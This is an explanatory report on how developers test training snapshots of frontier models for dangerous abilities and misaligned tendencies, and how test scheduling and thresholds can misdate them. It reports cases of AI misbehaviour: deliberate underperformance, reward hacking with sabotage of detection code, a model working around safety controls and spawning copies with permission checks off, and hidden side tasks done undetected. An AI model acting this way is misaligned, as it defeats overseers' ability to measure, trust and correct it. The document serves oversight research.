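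The test should also include kinds of questions that the fine-tuning left out. If all the training questions were about parents and siblings, a model that can reason about families should do nearly as well on questions about cousins. If it does well only on the kinds it was trained on, the fine-tuning probably taught it a narrow rule. Success on the new kinds is weaker evidence that the model had the ability before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can also teach a general skill.

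When an ability is dangerous, how easily a checkpoint can learn it may matter as much as whether the checkpoint already has it. If the developers release the weights, anyone with 5,000 suitable examples could do the same fine-tuning. In the invented results, the developers would need to treat the checkpoint at step 40,000 as a risk even though it did not yet have the ability.

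## Tests run during the training of frontier models

Developers test frontier models, the most capable of their time, for dangerous abilities before training is finished, to decide whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. Neither decision requires knowing exactly when an ability appeared, and the published records are much better evidence of what a model could do by its release than of when it could first do it. The main public record is the system card, a document that a developer releases with each new model.

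### Which snapshots developers test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 briefly describes tests run during training. Anthropic tested several snapshots (its term for checkpoints) with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" versions without that training, and the final release candidate. When a task required the model to act as an agent, Anthropic sampled each snapshot several times.

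The helpful-only versions matter because refusing is a task demand. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. Safety training can therefore make an ability seem to disappear late in training when the model has only become more likely to refuse.

Some snapshots did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic included the scores from every snapshot in its assessment, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This is sensible caution for a release decision, because somebody may find a way to make the released model do what an earlier version did readily. But the highest scores may come from several different snapshots, and readers can't tell from them which snapshot came first. Picking the highest score also tends to overstate ability slightly. If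 ten snapshots each had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the best score would average about 58% by luck alone.

Anthropic used a similar method for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair, published in September, bases the final judgement on the release candidate and on trends in the snapshots before it. The biology results came from different versions:

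| Test | Version of the model |
|---|---|
| Experts trying to plan an attack with the model's help | Generally an earlier helpful-only snapshot, with web search and research tools |
| Automated tests related to known weapons | For several scores, the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests related to new weapons | Final version |

Anthropic used the earlier snapshot for evaluations where refusals would have lowered the scores. It describes that snapshot as representative but doesn't say how far into training it was taken. A few pages earlier, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot. It probably meant only part of the chapter, but a reader who applied the sentence to the whole chapter would assign some scores to the wrong point in training.

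Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks safety training, refused or did poorly on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions. A model may also underperform on purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check for this. Another Claude model searched 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort. The transcripts came from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained snapshots. The check works only if the model leaves such signs, and Mowshowitz doubts that developers can count on this in future.

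OpenAI's newest dangerous-capability findings mostly apply to whole models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that OpenAI measured the highest cybersecurity scores without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

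The post also reports results for one and four attempts on a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If the pass mark were 60%, the ability would date from Sol if models were allowed four attempts, but from Astra if they were allowed one. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It solved far fewer, so most of its failures were probably on tasks it could rarely or never do.

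### When the rules call for a test

The first safety frameworks set the intervals between tests mainly by effective compute, the number of operations used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently models learn. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, called for them after every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three-month intervals cover improvements that developers make after pretraining, which may need very little compute.

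These intervals were better suited to comparing successive models than to following a single training run. If a developer tests a run each time its compute quadruples, and the last test falls at the end, the previous test falls a quarter of the way through. Any ability that first appears between the two tests gets the same date. A researcher using this schedule could not have told that sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B jumped during mid-training.

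More recent rules leave developers more choice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as points defined by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. It also asks for a fuller assessment before they put the model on the market. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes a commitment to evaluate models regularly and says the company generally tests several snapshots, but does not say how far apart they are.

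Anthropic now also publishes risk reports that cover all its models at once, on a separate schedule from its releases. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the period up to July 15 and has a section on review before internal deployment. A company's own staff may use a model for real work well before the public can, so a test just before public release comes too late to prevent any harm the model does inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training before they use their most advanced internal models for AI research.

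When a model may have crossed a danger threshold but Anthropic already has suitable safeguards in place, its policy allows it to spend less time determining whether the model did cross it. This is sensible, because the safeguards can protect against the capability either way, but it makes it harder to establish when the capability emerged. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 this way for help with known biological and chemical weapons.

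### Why compute is an unsteady clock

Within one pretraining run, compute is a reasonable measure of progress, because a model of fixed size uses about the same amount for each token. It is much less reliable for deciding when the next model needs testing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A rule that required new tests only when raw compute quadrupled could have missed important gains.

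Effective compute is meant to correct for changes in how efficiently models learn. If learning became six times as efficient each year, effective compute would quadruple in about nine months with no increase in raw compute. But the correction requires an estimate of efficiency, and a single estimate may not fit every ability. A new source of training data could make a model learn programming three times as efficiently without changing how efficiently it learns biology.

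Developers could instead schedule tests by pretraining loss, since it reflects both compute and better methods. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of loss over several years, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. The evaluation organisation METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At the new pace, a fall that used to take three months takes about 13 days. A rule that requires tests every three months therefore allows much more change between tests than it did when companies first adopted such rules.

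Loss has a serious gap of its own. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used to show this. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
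|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, although o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but was less capable than o1 or o3. Three Claude Sonnet models also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do but not the most.

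Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own text. And a developer under pressure to keep loss above a limit could get around it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could surely be built, and it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would do some good alongside other measures.

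The remaining option is to schedule tests by capability, running cheap automated tests often and starting expensive ones, such as trials with human experts, when scores on the cheap tests change. Kaplan favours measuring capability after post-training, along with whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Scheduling by capability avoids the problem with loss, but it works only if scores on the cheap tests change early enough. If those tests demand more than the ability they are meant to measure, their scores will change late and the expensive tests will start late too.

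### Warning thresholds and the margin below danger

An alert threshold is a score set below the dangerous level so that a developer has time to act. In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The alert meant that a revised model might reach that level within months.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and its ability rises by at most 20 percentage points between tests. A developer sets the warning at 30%. In the worst case, the model scores just below 30% on one test and about 50% on the next, which is still about 10 points below the dangerous level.

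Now suppose that an awkward answer format lowers every measured score by 15 points. A model that measures just below 30% can really do almost 45%. By the next test it can do almost 65%, and the developer gets the first warning after the model has become dangerous. To be safe, the margin between warning and danger has to be at least

margin = greatest growth between tests + demand gap

Here the margin is 35 points, so the warning should come at 25%. The formula assumes a constant demand gap, but Hu and Frank found that the gap tended to be larger in weaker models. If that holds here, the margin is most likely to be too small early in training, when a developer may feel safest.

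Under its first policy, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to leave a sixfold buffer before the dangerous level. After one full interval, only a factor of 1.5 remained for errors in testing. Task demands can cause a much larger error. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older models enough practice with exam questions, scores on MMLU began to rise at about one twenty-third of the compute originally needed. MMLU is an academic test, and little had been done beforehand to elicit the models' abilities, so the gap should be smaller in a careful test for dangerous abilities. Still, a twofold gap would have been enough to exhaust the buffer.

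Anthropic's current biology thresholds mark results that it considers notable, and they are easier to interpret together than one at a time:

| Automated test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.58 |
| DNA design | All criteria for all 10 targets, by at least one method | 1 of 10 targets |

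The model's score on the first long task is so close to the cutoff that slightly worse prompting could have put it below. On the questions with images, the model scores more than twice the notable level, but so do two earlier Claude models, so a pass no longer serves as a warning. Anthropic doubts that the DNA test reliably predicts whether the designs would work in a laboratory and plans to drop it. Anthropic concludes only that the model may have crossed the threshold for known weapons, which it had already assumed.

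As models pass the thresholds on automated tests, developers rely more on judgement. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the levels Anthropic had set for easily ruling out dangerous autonomy in AI research, so the company based its decision mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its employees. This is reasonable for a release, since the benchmark no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones, but a developer can't survey employees about a hundred training checkpoints they have never used.

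Relying on judgement also makes it hard to tell how much margin is left. In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not pose a serious risk from automated research. One of its two reasons was that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Two months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

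Mowshowitz therefore disagreed when Anthropic again decided that its next model had not crossed this threshold. He agreed with its decision on new biological weapons, but complained that the company hadn't made clear how much higher the scores would have had to be to change it. He also doubts that the method would give advance notice of a sudden improvement. Anthropic's August report lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment.

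### Acquiring an ability and acquiring a tendency

For alignment, the date when a model starts to misbehave may matter more than the date when it becomes able to. Developers can partly separate the two by testing a model both with safety training and without it (the "helpful-only" version). In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether models could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run one alone, and the fully trained version still refused. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a more serious level of risk, but the company called this result inconclusive because the test was too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets.

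*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) directly measured when a tendency emerged during training. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a checking program report that faulty code works. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, in one version by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where they knew it could cheat, and tested it for other kinds of misbehaviour throughout.

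Other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply at about the point when the model learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. For example, when the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It could presumably have written deliberately poor code much earlier, but reinforcement learning made it more likely to do so.

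In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the broader misbehaviour did not appear. The researchers think a model that learns to cheat while regarding it as wrong becomes more willing to do other things it regards as wrong. If so, a developer can't date the onset of sabotage from the onset of cheating alone, because sabotage also depends on what the model learned about whether cheating is acceptable.

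The timing is weak evidence of when ordinary training would produce the same change. The researchers supplied knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that allowed them, and both choices probably brought the onset forward. Reinforcement learning itself may also have made the rise sharper. A cheat that works is rewarded, which makes the next cheat more likely, so a model can go quickly from cheating rarely to cheating often. But the study shows that a developer who tests only for the behaviour that training rewards could miss a larger change that happens at the same time.

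Whether the tendency seemed to go away also depended on the test. After safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A researcher using only chat-like tests would have concluded that the problem had ended at a checkpoint where it was still present.

Rare tendencies are even harder to date. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls or starting copies of itself with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If a snapshot did something like this once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses would miss it about nine times in ten. When a test first detects the behaviour, earlier snapshots might therefore already have had the same tendency.

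### Testing until the model passes

Repeated tests during training can also make the last result less trustworthy. A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 argued that if developers test many snapshots for bad behaviour and keep adjusting training until one passes, the model they release is certain to pass. Passing then no longer shows that the model is well behaved, because it may have learned to do well in the particular cases tested, or passed by luck while other snapshots from the same process failed.

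Suppose that a badly behaved snapshot passes by luck 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 independent bad snapshots passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose also that a well-behaved snapshot passes 95% of the time, and that before testing, the developer thinks the training process is equally likely to produce good snapshots or bad ones. A pass on a single test then raises the chance that the snapshot is good from 50% to 95%. If the developer instead tests up to 20 snapshots and stops at the first pass, a good process will almost always yield a pass, but a bad process will yield one 64% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the snapshot is good to only about 61%.

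Snapshots from one training run are not independent, so 64% overstates the chance of a lucky pass when a developer simply tests the same run 20 times. If all 20 snapshots would pass or fail together, the chance would stay at 5%. Adjusting training between tests makes a misleading pass more likely, though, because the changes may fix exactly the cases in the test.

In tests for dangerous abilities, Anthropic uses the highest score from any snapshot, so testing more snapshots makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. The effect is reversed in tests of behaviour if a developer releases the first snapshot that passes, because each extra test is another chance for a flawed model to pass by luck.

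Researchers who worked on the Claude 4 assessment replied that they had not trained the model on examples resembling a fixed test of whether it was faking good behaviour. They said that when they had used one test heavily during training, they gave other tests more weight in the final judgement, but that they had not kept any test entirely aside until the end. One of them also accepted that much of the same problem would return if developers kept changing a model until their best attempts to provoke bad behaviour failed.

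They also argued that testing early snapshots makes it harder for a deceptive model to escape notice, because it would probably have made a mistake at some point. This is a good reason to test throughout training, provided that developers examine any earlier failures as well as the final result. A model that misbehaved at three of ten snapshots and then stopped deserves more suspicion than one that never misbehaved, even if both end with the same score.

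Their confidence rested partly on the view that Claude Opus 4 could not consistently hide its aims. That argument is weaker for newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

A new test, used once after all the adjustments, would restore much of the lost evidence. In the example, a bad process would produce a model that passed both the first round and the new test only about 3% of the time. The new test has to cover different situations, because a model that has learned the old cases would also pass similar ones. If the model fails and the developer goes back to training, the test has become part of the process and the developer needs another one.

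### What an outsider can date

An outsider can usually work out from these records which released model first passed a developer's test. For example, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had published an update on the assessment before the release, so the ability existed somewhat earlier. But the records don't show whether it appeared in pretraining or in reinforcement learning, and an outsider couldn't distinguish the effects of a better base model from those of better training in tool use.

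System cards are also hard to compare because the tests change. After Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. Anthropic recently changed its virology questions that include images to suit the settings of newer models. On the new version, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the old version, Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 and Opus 5 had scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but someone looking for the first model to reach 0.58 would get a different answer from each version.

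Evaluators with inside access can see more, but they can't always share it. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and which of its findings depended on it.

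Anthropic acknowledges the problem in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of Anthropic's research done by AI. If they can also compare training snapshots, they could check claims about when an ability appeared without making the underlying data public.

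Developers could publish much better dates without revealing how they train their models. For each snapshot tested, they could report the stage of training, roughly how much of it was complete, whether the snapshot had been through safety training, the score, and the number of attempts. Opus 4.6's developers already had most of this information when they judged the trends during its training. Even a table of five snapshots would show whether an ability was present before reinforcement learning began.
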